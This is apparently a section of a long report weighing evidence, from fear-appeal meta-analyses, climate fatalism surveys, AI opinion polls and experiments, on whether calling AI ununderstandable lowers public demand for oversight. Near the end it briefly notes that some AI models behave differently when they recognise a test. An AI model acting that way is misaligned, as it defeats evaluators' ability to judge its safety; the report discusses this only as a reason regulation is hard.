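According to premise 5, citizens and lawmakers who hear that nobody can understand AI will ask for less oversight. Researchers in health and climate communication have spent decades testing what people do after reading alarming or discouraging messages. Much of this work randomly assigns people to messages, so it can show causes and not just correlations. None of it concerns AI, so it supports or weakens premise 5 only by analogy.

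### Three kinds of warning

A clinic could warn people only that tetanus is dangerous, or it could add that vaccination prevents it or that nothing does. People often confuse the plain warning with the hopeless one. "Climate doom", for example, can mean that warming will be terrible or that nobody can stop it. The argument about AI is about hopelessness, so an experiment that only frightens people doesn't test it.

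The best-known theory of how people respond to such warnings is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. Those who think it trivial or unlikely ignore the message. Those who are frightened go on to ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). These two judgments are close to Bandura's outcome and efficacy expectations.

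*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes two ways people respond to a frightening health warning. They either control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated, or control their fear. Someone who expects the vaccine to fail is still frightened but sees no way to protect themselves. They can feel better only by avoiding the subject, deciding that the risk isn't real or dismissing the warning as scaremongering.

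If this is right, frightening people who think nothing will help could make them less likely to act than if they had read nothing. Premise 5 requires only a weaker effect, that people who hear "impossible" do less than they would have if they had heard "hard".

### What fear achieves without a remedy

Researchers usually report the effect of a message as $d$, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how much individuals' scores vary:

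$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{message}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

When $d$ is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 62 percent of the comparison group.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message and the other saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an average $d$ of 0.29. The effect was larger when the message included a statement that the recommended action would work or that people could carry it out ($d$ = 0.43) than when it did not ($d$ = 0.21).

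A plain warning has a small effect, and a warning with a remedy has an effect about twice as large. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages made things worse on average, which counts against the idea that fear paralyses people unless the message also offers a solution. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones.

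The remedy may not explain all of the difference between 0.43 and 0.21, because the two figures come from different studies. Researchers who mention a remedy may also tend to recommend easier actions, and messages about one-off actions such as a vaccination did better than messages about habits such as exercise. Most of the results also concern attitudes or intentions rather than behaviour. Messages that stressed only the severity of a threat clearly changed attitudes and intentions, but the estimate of their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to rule out zero.

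### Telling people that an action won't work

A message can leave out a remedy without denying that one exists. Someone who reads that HIV is dangerous, with no mention of condoms, can rely on what they already believe about condoms. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, therefore separated messages that cast doubt on whether the recommended action worked from messages that didn't discuss it, and did the same for how easy the action was. They combined 158 comparisons of a frightening message with a milder one or none, covering 19,736 people. The table gives the average effect on intentions and behaviour.

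| What people read about the recommended action | Comparisons | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| It doesn't work, or not well | 17 | 0.23 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| They can do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| It is difficult to do | 10 | 0.09 |
| Nothing about whether they can do it | 104 | 0.31 |

Only telling people that the action works made a statistically significant difference. Casting doubt on the action did no visible harm compared with not mentioning whether it works, which is some evidence against premise 5. But few experiments tried casting doubt, and their messages were much milder than "nothing works". In one, people read that it is possible to catch HIV even while using a condom, which is true and compatible with condoms being very effective. In another, they read that breast self-examination was less effective at detecting cancer. Bigsby and Albarracín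 suggest that researchers seldom try to lower people's confidence because they consider it unethical.

The row for "difficult" seems to fit the argument about AI even less well. That argument depends on "impossible" discouraging people more than "hard", yet the messages about difficulty had the smallest effect of all. Those ten comparisons involved only 575 people, and the shortfall could easily be due to chance. The messages also described a different kind of difficulty. In one experiment, people with bulimia read that it would be hard for them to admit their problem to a stranger. "AI is very hard to understand" describes a difficulty for specialists, which doesn't make it any harder to write to a member of parliament.

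Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the topic and the recommended action stay the same. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 such comparisons, with 2,166 people who all read a frightening message. Those who also read that the action would work scored much higher than the others ($d$ = 0.79). But some of the others read that it wouldn't work and some read nothing about it, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of hopelessness.

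Some of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues list fit Witte's theory closely. In Smalec and Klingle's bulimia experiment, the more frightening message made people more likely to report seeking help if they had also read that it would be easy ($d$ = 1.40), and less likely if they had read that it would be hard ($d$ = −0.60). But each figure comes from only 22 people, so the apparent backfire may be due to chance. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on messages about smoking, which had over 270 people in each condition, fear strengthened intentions by 0.81 with a strong statement of efficacy and had no effect with a weak one. In a study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, however, fear worked best when people read no reassurance at all.

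Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then recorded what people did. Frightening people changed their behaviour only if they also had good reason to think the action would work and that they could do it ($d$ = 0.31). On this evidence, frightening people without giving them that reason has little effect on their behaviour, good or bad. Giving them that reason changed behaviour only if they were also frightened ($d$ = 0.71).

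Researchers still disagree about whether to use fear. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back to at least 1969, and describes opponents who think fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in rare cases. The evidence on both sides suggests that it helps to tell frightened people about an action that works. Much of the disagreement about fear itself would be easier to settle if more studies measured behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening material made no difference.

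### Gloom in 63 countries

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than tetanus is, because no individual can remove the threat alone. In the largest experiment on climate messages, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts had proposed the messages and rated them in advance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the messages or to a passage from *Great Expectations*, then measured four things:

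- belief in climate change, from 0 to 100
- support for nine climate policies, from 0 to 100
- willingness to share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media
- effort in a tedious task that paid for real trees

In the task, participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they finished paid for one tree, up to eight, and they could stop whenever they liked.

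One deliberately gloomy message told participants that climate change was happening faster than scientists had expected, and that people who worried about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". It raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message, but reduced the number of trees participants contributed. Whether the message counts as a success therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

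We would expect the drop in tree planting from premise 5, but there are other possible explanations. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, they still found some reductions, and they found that five other messages increased planting. They suggest that dwelling on the scale of the problem may have made planting a few trees seem futile, and they mention learned helplessness. They also considered whether people who had just backed a policy or agreed to share felt they had done enough, but this fits poorly with the data because people who supported climate policies more also planted more trees.

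None of the 11 messages told people that nothing would work, so it is a guess that gloomy readers concluded action was futile. The message closest to the opposite described successful collective action, including the recovery of the ozone layer and protests that had changed policy in the American Midwest. It raised support for climate policies among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately, but it wasn't among the five messages that increased planting.

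Premise 5 is about asking for oversight, which is closer to supporting policies than to planting trees. On average, none of the messages detectably lowered policy support. The gloomy message did lower it among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, who may have found the message exaggerated. If public opinion about AI works similarly, dire statements would be most likely to put off people who doubt that there is a problem.

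All the effects on policy support were small. The most successful message, which asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future, added 2.6 points out of 100. A discouraging remark about AI might therefore have little effect on any one listener's support for a policy. But participants spent only a few minutes on each message, while some people have been reading for years that nobody understands AI.

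The experiment also gives a reason to distrust the common intuition that hopeless talk makes the public give up. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the effects on American participants. Both groups predicted the effects on tree planting poorly compared with simple rules, such as assuming there would be none.

### What fatalists do

Surveys cover far more people who really believe that nothing can be done. *The influence of fatalistic beliefs about climate change on behavioural change* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) used two surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to say that they had changed their behaviour or would pay to address the problem. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to say they had done or would do these things, but fatalism weakened that link.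 Mayer and Smith advise communicators to describe climate change as difficult but solvable. The argument about AI implies almost the same advice for AI researchers.

The surveys can't show that fatalism causes inaction. Someone who doesn't want to give up his car or pay more for petrol has a motive to believe that doing so would do no good, so the inaction may come first. Distrust of governments could also cause both fatalism and inaction, by making people doubt that any policy will work and refuse to pay for one. The surveys also relied on what people said about their behaviour and their willingness to pay, so some fatalists may just have been more candid than other respondents.

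Health researchers have found a similar pattern for cancer. *Fatalistic Beliefs about Cancer Prevention and Three Prevention Behaviors* (Niederdeppe and Levy, 2007) used a 2003 national survey of American adults, in which about 27 percent agreed that there isn't much people can do to lower their chances of getting cancer. People with fatalistic beliefs were less likely to follow some of the usual advice on exercise, diet and smoking. Fatalism was also more common among people with less education, who may have less money and time for healthy habits. The analysis adjusted for education, but a single survey can't rule out other causes of both fatalism and unhealthy habits.

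Fatalism goes with inaction in 48 countries and in two quite different fields, so it deserves attention, but these findings don't prove that it causes inaction. It may be mostly an excuse, in which case correcting it would change little, because people who don't want to act would find another. *I have no future*, a commentary on "climate doomism", presents despair as a cause of inaction, which goes further than the evidence. Its argument that doomism is also bad science is better supported, since every reduction in warming limits the damage. That would be a reason to correct the belief even if it had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

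### When good news makes people relax

*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether hopeful messages motivate people to act on climate change. Growth in global carbon emissions had slowed, and 2014 was the first year in 40 with no growth at all. In the study, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also didn't make people feel that action was more likely to work.

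Witte's model can account for this. The good news made the threat seem smaller without giving readers anything to do, so they had less reason to act and no more confidence in acting. The pessimistic message was that progress was slow, not that it was impossible, so people may well have taken it as a reason to try harder. In an earlier survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions about climate change were associated with more motivation and a stronger sense that action works, while hope was much more weakly associated with either.

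So a researcher who replaces "nobody can understand AI" with a promise that the field will soon succeed might also weaken the demand for oversight. Describing the problem as serious and unsolved, but possible to make progress on, avoids both mistakes, though Hornsey and Fielding didn't test a message like that.

### Newer experiments

In more recent climate studies, too, people's feelings and beliefs were easier to change than their behaviour, though there are exceptions. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, compared 17 ways of encouraging action, starting from the observation that people may do nothing because they see climate change as distant or think their actions have no impact. According to Anthropocene's *Many people believe climate change is happening, but most don't act* (2025), the best approach was to get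 people to think about the future, especially their own and that of people they care about. Feedback on people's own carbon footprints, which environmental agencies have long recommended, did not change behaviour.

Thinking about the future doesn't always make people more willing to support climate action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter that appeared to come from their own child as an adult. Both letters made parents more concerned for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages* summarises a study of 13,000 Americans in which persuasive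 messages also shifted beliefs about climate change but not donations.

None of these experiments compares "impossible" with "difficult", and apparently nobody has published one that does. Bilén and colleagues have registered a large American survey experiment, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, on how people expect climate change to affect society in the long run, which is due to end in January 2027. Judging by its title, it will come closer to the question than earlier work, although beliefs about how bad the future will be differ from beliefs about whether anyone can change it.

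A direct test could use the same design as the imagined experiment on grant reviewers, but with members of the public reading about a threat. A third group would read no expert opinion, to show whether "very hard" also discourages people. The researchers would need to measure whether people give up money or time, for example by donating or volunteering for an hour, as well as whether they support policies. They would also need genuine expert statements, so they could only study threats on which experts disagree, which is probably one reason nobody has run the test.

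### How AI differs

A person who reads about tetanus can get vaccinated this week, but a person who reads about AI can do much less. They can vote, sign a petition, write to a representative or stop using a product, but most of these actions work only if many others do the same and officials then act competently. To believe that acting will help, they need confidence in other people and in institutions, and most health experiments don't measure that kind of confidence.

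Frightening messages may also have less effect when they are about problems that everyone shares. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, such messages had an average effect of 0.55 when they were about cancer but only 0.06 when they were about the environment or society. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found a larger effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics. Either way, most of the health evidence comes from topics on which people can protect themselves, so it may exaggerate the effect of any message about AI.

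A more basic difference is that "Climate change cannot be stopped" is a claim about the response, whereas "AI cannot be understood" is primarily a claim about the threat and may make AI sound more dangerous. A government could test an AI system it didn't understand, restrict its use or order its owner to switch it off, just as officials can ground a type of aircraft before anyone knows why it crashes. For people who recognize this, the message is a reason to worry more but not a reason to doubt that oversight would work, so Witte's model predicts that they would ask for more of it.

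The claim that AI can't be understood undermines any remedy that depends on understanding it. A law that requires a lender to give its true reasons for an automated refusal seems pointless to someone who thinks nobody can find those reasons. That person might demand stricter oversight instead, such as a ban on automated refusals. But someone else could conclude from the same claim that nobody can do anything about AI, and see no point in having a regulator.

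## The public's sense of control over AI and its support for regulation

Pollsters have often asked whether people want the government to regulate AI, but rarely whether they think anyone can understand it. They ask about control more often than about understanding, and readers can easily confuse three beliefs in the answers: that AI can't be understood, that the respondent has no control over it, and that society has no control over it.

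People can hold any of these beliefs without the others. For about 70 years nobody knew how aspirin relieved pain, yet patients could decide whether to take it and governments could decide who sold it. Physicists understand nuclear weapons, but an ordinary citizen has no say in whether a government launches one. Premise 5 implies that people who think AI is unintelligible conclude that society can't control it, and so ask for less oversight. But feeling personally powerless could easily lead people to want more oversight, because someone who can't control AI alone has a reason to want a government that can.

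### Feeling powerless and wanting rules

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. In the survey, 57 percent said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and only 13 percent said they had a great deal or quite a bit. About 61 percent wanted more control, up from 55 percent in 2024. These questions were only about personal control. Someone could have answered "none" because her employer had added an AI assistant to the office software, and still have believed that its engineers knew exactly how it worked.

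A later Pew question comes closer to measuring the belief that society has no control. In February 2026, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But the answers seem to depend partly on who is in office. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the share with little or no confidence rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. A change in beliefs about AI itself would probably not have moved the two parties in opposite directions.

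Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 65 percent held this view, while 8 percent said the government had done too much. In a second survey in June and July, 68 percent said "too little." Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the change as 2.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so opinion may not have changed. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said "too little" in both surveys.

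The first Annenberg survey overlapped with Pew's. If both samples represent the same population, at least 67 + 65 − 100 = 32 percent of Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively and also think it has done too little. This is evidence against the simplest version of premise 5, in which people who lose faith in oversight stop asking for it.

The totals can't show whether feeling powerless raises or lowers demand for regulation, though. Suppose 57 percent of people feel powerless. If 60 percent of them and 76 percent of everyone else want more regulation, the total is about 67 percent. The total is also about 67 percent if 74 percent of the powerless and 58 percent of everyone else want it. A pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to find out whether those who feel powerless are more or less likely to want regulation, and even then couldn't be sure that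 one belief caused the other.

Annenberg's wording is also a little ambiguous, because a person who thinks the government has done too little may want it to act now or may think it is too late.

Other researchers have compared answers from the same people, although they asked about trust instead of control. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour measures such as slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. This is consistent with premise 5, since people who distrust a regulator may expect little from regulation. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. This may be partly because the survey question was whether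 people agreed that "AI requires regulation", and someone can agree with that without having confidence in the officials who would write the rules.

Both studies found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also reviews earlier work and reports that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as the erosion of human agency. Telling people that they are losing control may therefore make them want more oversight.

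### Answers that cost nothing

People who tell a pollster that the government should do more may never think about the issue again. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The paper reports that hardly anyone searched the web for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers were covering suicides linked to chatbots. It also cites research suggesting that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and interest groups mostly decide what happens. If so, 68 percent support in a poll may have little effect on the law.

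Premise 5 predicts this lack of engagement. But people may simply have more pressing worries than AI, such as finding a job, and these could keep them from writing to a politician whether or not they think AI can be understood.

Annenberg's results on data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, suggest that people react more strongly to something nearby. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two surveys, while opinion on regulation barely changed. Neighbours worry about a data centre's energy costs and can object at a planning meeting, whereas it is much less obvious where to object to an AI model. However, the surveys measured only opinion and did not record whether anyone went to a meeting.

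### An experiment on AI in government

In an experiment in the United Kingdom, some participants read that nobody could understand an AI system that the government was using. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people on an online panel. Each person read three descriptions of government work: checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and deciding which defendants to release on bail. The researchers randomly assigned one of five versions of each description:

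- **Human:** officials do the work, with delays, mistakes or inconsistent decisions.
- **Benefits:** AI helps to do the work faster and more consistently.
- **Dependency:** AI brings the same benefits, but officials have come to rely on it and lost the expertise to check it.
- **Contestability:** AI brings the same benefits, but people struggle to challenge its decisions.
- **Assessability:** AI brings the same benefits, but nobody outside the company that made it can find out how it decides, and in some versions nobody at all can.

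After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control, both from 1 to 7. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or the same amount.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| Benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

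Even the favourable description of AI made people feel less in control, although it also made them trust the government more. Wuttke and colleagues compare every version with the human one. Comparing the assessability version with the benefits version is more useful for premise 5, because they differ only by one added passage. That passage lowered trust by about 1.1 points and raised the sense of lost control by about 0.9.

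Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of people who read about one of the three problems wanted the state to use less AI, depending on the problem. They felt they were losing control and wanted the government to regain some of it, which is close to the reverse of premise 5. But wanting a tax office to use less AI isn't the same as wanting stricter rules for AI companies, and participants didn't have to act on their preference.

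The assessability passage also made claims that weren't about understanding. In the tax version, participants read that "No one can understand which criteria the AI actually uses", but also that the manufacturer refused to disclose its rules, that critics suspected the system of favouring the wealthy, and that independent checks were impossible. Secrecy and unfairness would probably have alarmed participants even without the claim about understanding, and a government could end the secrecy by law. No participants read that scientists might one day explain the system, so the experiment can't show whether people respond differently to AI that can never be understood and AI that isn't understood yet.

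The measure of lost control combines two of the beliefs that we must keep separate under premise 5. One of its statements, that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", is about society. The other, that anonymous forces make the decisions that affect the participant's life, is personal. Participants tended to answer the two similarly, but Wuttke and colleagues report effects only on the average.

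Most of the paper's figures are consistent, and the averages for the five versions, for example, match the overall averages. But the claim that the effects held in all three areas of government is too strong. For welfare, the benefits version's effect on lost control just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the dependency and contestability versions didn't significantly reduce trust. The assessability version had significant effects on both measures in every area.

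Wuttke and colleagues give the same figure, 45.4 percent, for both the share of people who wanted more AI after reading the human version and the share who felt a lack of control after reading it. The first figure looks right, because the separate results for tax, welfare and bail imply that about 44 percent wanted more AI. The second is plausible, because the average was just above the midpoint of the scale, but it could be a copying error.

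### Young people who expect AI to win

In 2019, online privacy researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow used the term "digital resignation" to describe how people feel when they want to control their data but believe they can't. Someone who dislikes being tracked may click "accept" on every website because refusing seems useless. Draper and Turow considered this a reasonable response to the power of the companies that collect the data, not a result of ignorance.

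Some people in Pew's 2025 survey may be resigned about AI. Fifty-seven percent said they had little or no control and 61 percent said they wanted more, so at least 18 percent said both. But resigned people have also stopped trying to get control, and the two questions didn't measure that.

Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, extend the idea to what they call AI resignation. They base it on workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German students aged 15 to 18, who discussed social media, AI tools, data protection and popular stories about AI. Many of the students felt hopeless about the future and doubted their own influence. One had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, because they thought AI would probably soon be able to do the job. Others had set limits on their screen time, switched them off and blamed their own lack of self-control.

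AI resignation is the feeling among young people that AI is inevitable and has already determined their future, so they have little power to change anything. Siebold and colleagues argue that this resignation benefits technology companies, because resigned people are less likely to resist AI in their own lives or to press for stricter regulation.

Workshops like these can show that a feeling exists, how people describe it and what they connect it with, including things a pollster might never have thought to ask about, such as abandoned plans to become an architect. They can't show how common the feeling is among teenagers, and a day spent discussing data protection and stories about AI may itself have made students gloomier. The claim about regulation comes from social theory rather than any record of what the students did afterwards. Siebold and colleagues themselves cite surveys that found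 young people to be more politically engaged than earlier generations. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 said the government had done too little about AI, slightly more than in any older group, though only 213 people of that age took part.

The students were also resigned because they saw AI's progress as inevitable. The would-be architect feared that AI would be good at designing buildings, and learning that engineers understood how it did so would have been no comfort. How well experts understand a technology need not determine whether people think it can be stopped. The workshops therefore give some support to a different argument, that telling people AI's progress is inevitable discourages them from trying to influence it.

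### Testing the words people read

Warnings of human extinction are probably the most frightening messages about AI, but campaigners have found that other messages appeal to people more. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they saw any given message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction and similar threats, which the researchers call existential risk, did worst. According to the abstract, this was true of every demographic group, but among people aged 18 to 24 the theme came fourth out of six.

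A warning of extinction may come with a plan to prevent it, so the lower ranking of the extinction messages isn't necessarily evidence that hopeless warnings make people disengage. The method also only ranks messages against each other. The test didn't include a petition, but if the extinction messages doubled the number of people who signed one and the messages about jobs tripled it, the extinction messages would still rank lower.

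The winning theme might not achieve much either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. All four researchers work for advocacy or campaign organisations and want to find messages that mobilise people, so a test of actual behaviour would be more useful to them too.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by writing that a model "thinks", changes how the public sees it. Critics often complain that such language misleads people. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of these readers got a version with human-like descriptions,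 and the other half got the same articles without them. Another group read articles warning of catastrophe. The final sample was 815 participants, after the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test.

Before and after reading, participants gave their views on several questions, including whether humans might lose control of AI, for example by no longer being able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When both technologies were analysed together, the evidence favoured the hypothesis that human-like language made no real difference to views on losing control. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive.

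In one version of the articles on language models, people read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. So 337 people read almost exactly the kind of statement that worries people who make the argument about AI, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure its effect. The researchers have published the answers, so someone could check whether views on control shifted more among these people than among those who read about recommendation systems. The comparison would be rough, because the articles differed in many other ways.

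The 97 people who read the catastrophe articles came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The loss of confidence in testing matters more for premise 5, because people who doubt a form of oversight have less reason to ask for it. But participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, so the apparent drop may come from the change in questions. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more reliable. Hou and colleagues couldn't tell whether the articles changed views on losing control, and they didn't ask about support for regulation.

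### When mystery is attractive

Some people may like AI more because they don't understand it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used data from several countries and six further studies to show that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. People in four surveys had expected the opposite. Those who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Their enthusiasm didn't come from thinking AI was more capable or more ethical. The researchers suggest that explaining AI to people could make it less appealing.

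The finding may be narrower than it sounds. A reanalysis of usage by product, *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026), found that people who knew less about AI were more likely to have tried several of the less common products, such as image generators and wellness apps. This didn't show that they were keener on AI in general or used it more intensively. In medicine, greater familiarity with AI may increase both hope and worry. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) found that people more familiar with AI were more likely to see automated medical decisions as helpful and fair, but also as risky.

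If mystery attracts people to AI, it could weaken support for regulation without making anyone feel hopeless. Someone who finds a chatbot wonderful may see no need to regulate it. This would fit the finding in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that people who know more about AI are more likely to support regulating it. Premise 5 would then be right that mystery reduces support for regulation but wrong about why, and a campaign to give people hope would not address the cause.

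It matters whether people think AI is a mystery only to them or to everyone. An audience enjoys a magic show partly because the magician knows how the tricks work, and would be alarmed if the magician made an assistant vanish and then admitted to having no idea where she was. People who know little about AI may assume that its makers understand it, as Tully and colleagues' participants may have done. Being told that nobody understands AI would contradict that assumption, so it might make AI seem alarming rather than magical.

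### The missing experiment

No study described here compares people who read that nobody understands AI yet with people who read that nobody ever can. Researchers could adapt the experiment imagined for grant reviewers by giving members of the public a page about AI that differs between groups by only a few sentences. One group would read that some experts think nobody understands large AI models yet but people could with enough work. A second group would read that other experts think nobody ever will, and a third would read neither view.

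Half of each of the first two groups would also read that officials can test an AI system, restrict its use or switch it off without understanding how it works. This would show whether people are less discouraged when they know this.

The researchers would then ask separately whether anyone will ever be able to explain AI, whether participants can influence how AI affects their own lives, and whether the country can control it. Next, participants might receive £5 and choose how much to give to a group that campaigns for AI oversight. They could also write letters to their member of parliament, which the researchers would actually send. The letters would show what kind of oversight people wanted, such as a duty to explain decisions or a ban on some uses. A month later, the researchers could invite everyone to take part in a public consultation to see whether any difference had lasted.

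Few people write letters, so the experiment would have to be large. Let $p_1$ be the share of "not yet" readers who write and $p_2$ the share of "cannot" readers who do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. If the share falls from 10 to 5 percent, about 430 people per group are enough. If it falls only from 10 to 8 percent, each group needs about 3,200. The effects of climate messages on policy support were small, so it would be safer to plan for the larger number.

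If premise 5 is right, people who read that AI cannot be understood will give less money, write fewer letters and have less faith in the country's ability to control AI than people who read that it is not yet understood. If they write just as often but ask for bans instead of explanations, the "cannot" claim has changed which rules people want without reducing the demand for rules. If the claim discourages only people who haven't read that officials can act without understanding AI, experts who sincerely believe that nobody will ever understand it could avoid most of the harm by adding a sentence that says officials can still act.

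## Opacity as an argument in law and policy

Premise 5 covers lawmakers as well as citizens. Lawmakers rarely take part in experiments, but they and their advisers argue in public, so we can look at what they conclude from the fact that nobody fully understands AI. They draw at least three different conclusions, each of which needs two further premises.

| Conclusion | Premise about evidence | Premise about law |
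|---|---|---|
| Restrict these systems | Nobody can show that a system is safe without understanding how it works | Companies shouldn't use a powerful system until someone has shown that it is safe |
| Don't demand explanations | Any explanation simple enough to follow would be false | A law shouldn't demand what nobody can truthfully supply |
| Check behaviour instead | Tests and monitoring can show whether a system is safe enough for a particular use | Regulators need to know how well a system works, not how it works |

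Of the arguments that appeal to AI's opacity, only the one against requiring explanations depends on AI being impossible, rather than just hard, to understand. If it is just hard, a law that requires explanations might push companies to figure out how their systems work or to choose simpler models. The argument for restricting AI applies either way, though a restriction might be temporary if understanding is hard and permanent if it is impossible. Checking behaviour is useful even for systems that people understand completely. So if calling AI impossible to understand weakens the law, it will probably do so by making explanation requirements look pointless.

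### Restricting what nobody understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of restricting AI, want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they contrast today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could explain what every number in the program meant and predict with some confidence what would happen if they changed one.

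One of the most impressive results on a modern model that the two had seen by December 2024 fell far short of this. Language models at the time tended to answer that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the independent lab Transluce looked at which parts of a small model were most active when it gave this answer. Some of those parts had previously responded to the attacks of September 11, to dates and to Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that fixing the same mistake in a five-line program would be trivial.

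The example shows that engineers can't yet correct a model as easily as they correct ordinary software. Arguing for restriction also requires assuming that only understanding a system could show it to be safe. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They point out that nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's mind before letting her operate. Hospitals and licensing bodies examine her, supervise her training, monitor her results and take away her licence if necessary. Konrad and colleagues add that a general ban would cover uses in which AI does better than the available alternatives.

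The comparison with surgeons works well for credit scoring or medical diagnosis, where a bad system harms some people before somebody notices and withdraws it. It works less well for the disasters that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because revoking a licence helps only if the harm so far is limited and someone can still revoke it. People also have long experience of other people, so they can reasonably expect that a surgeon who operates well under supervision will operate well alone. They have much less experience of AI models, some of which behave differently when they recognise a test.

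### A firm that declared the problem solved

If poor understanding of AI is a reason to restrict it, people who oppose restrictions have a reason to deny that AI is poorly understood. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz denied it in submissions to the US president, the US Senate and the UK Parliament.

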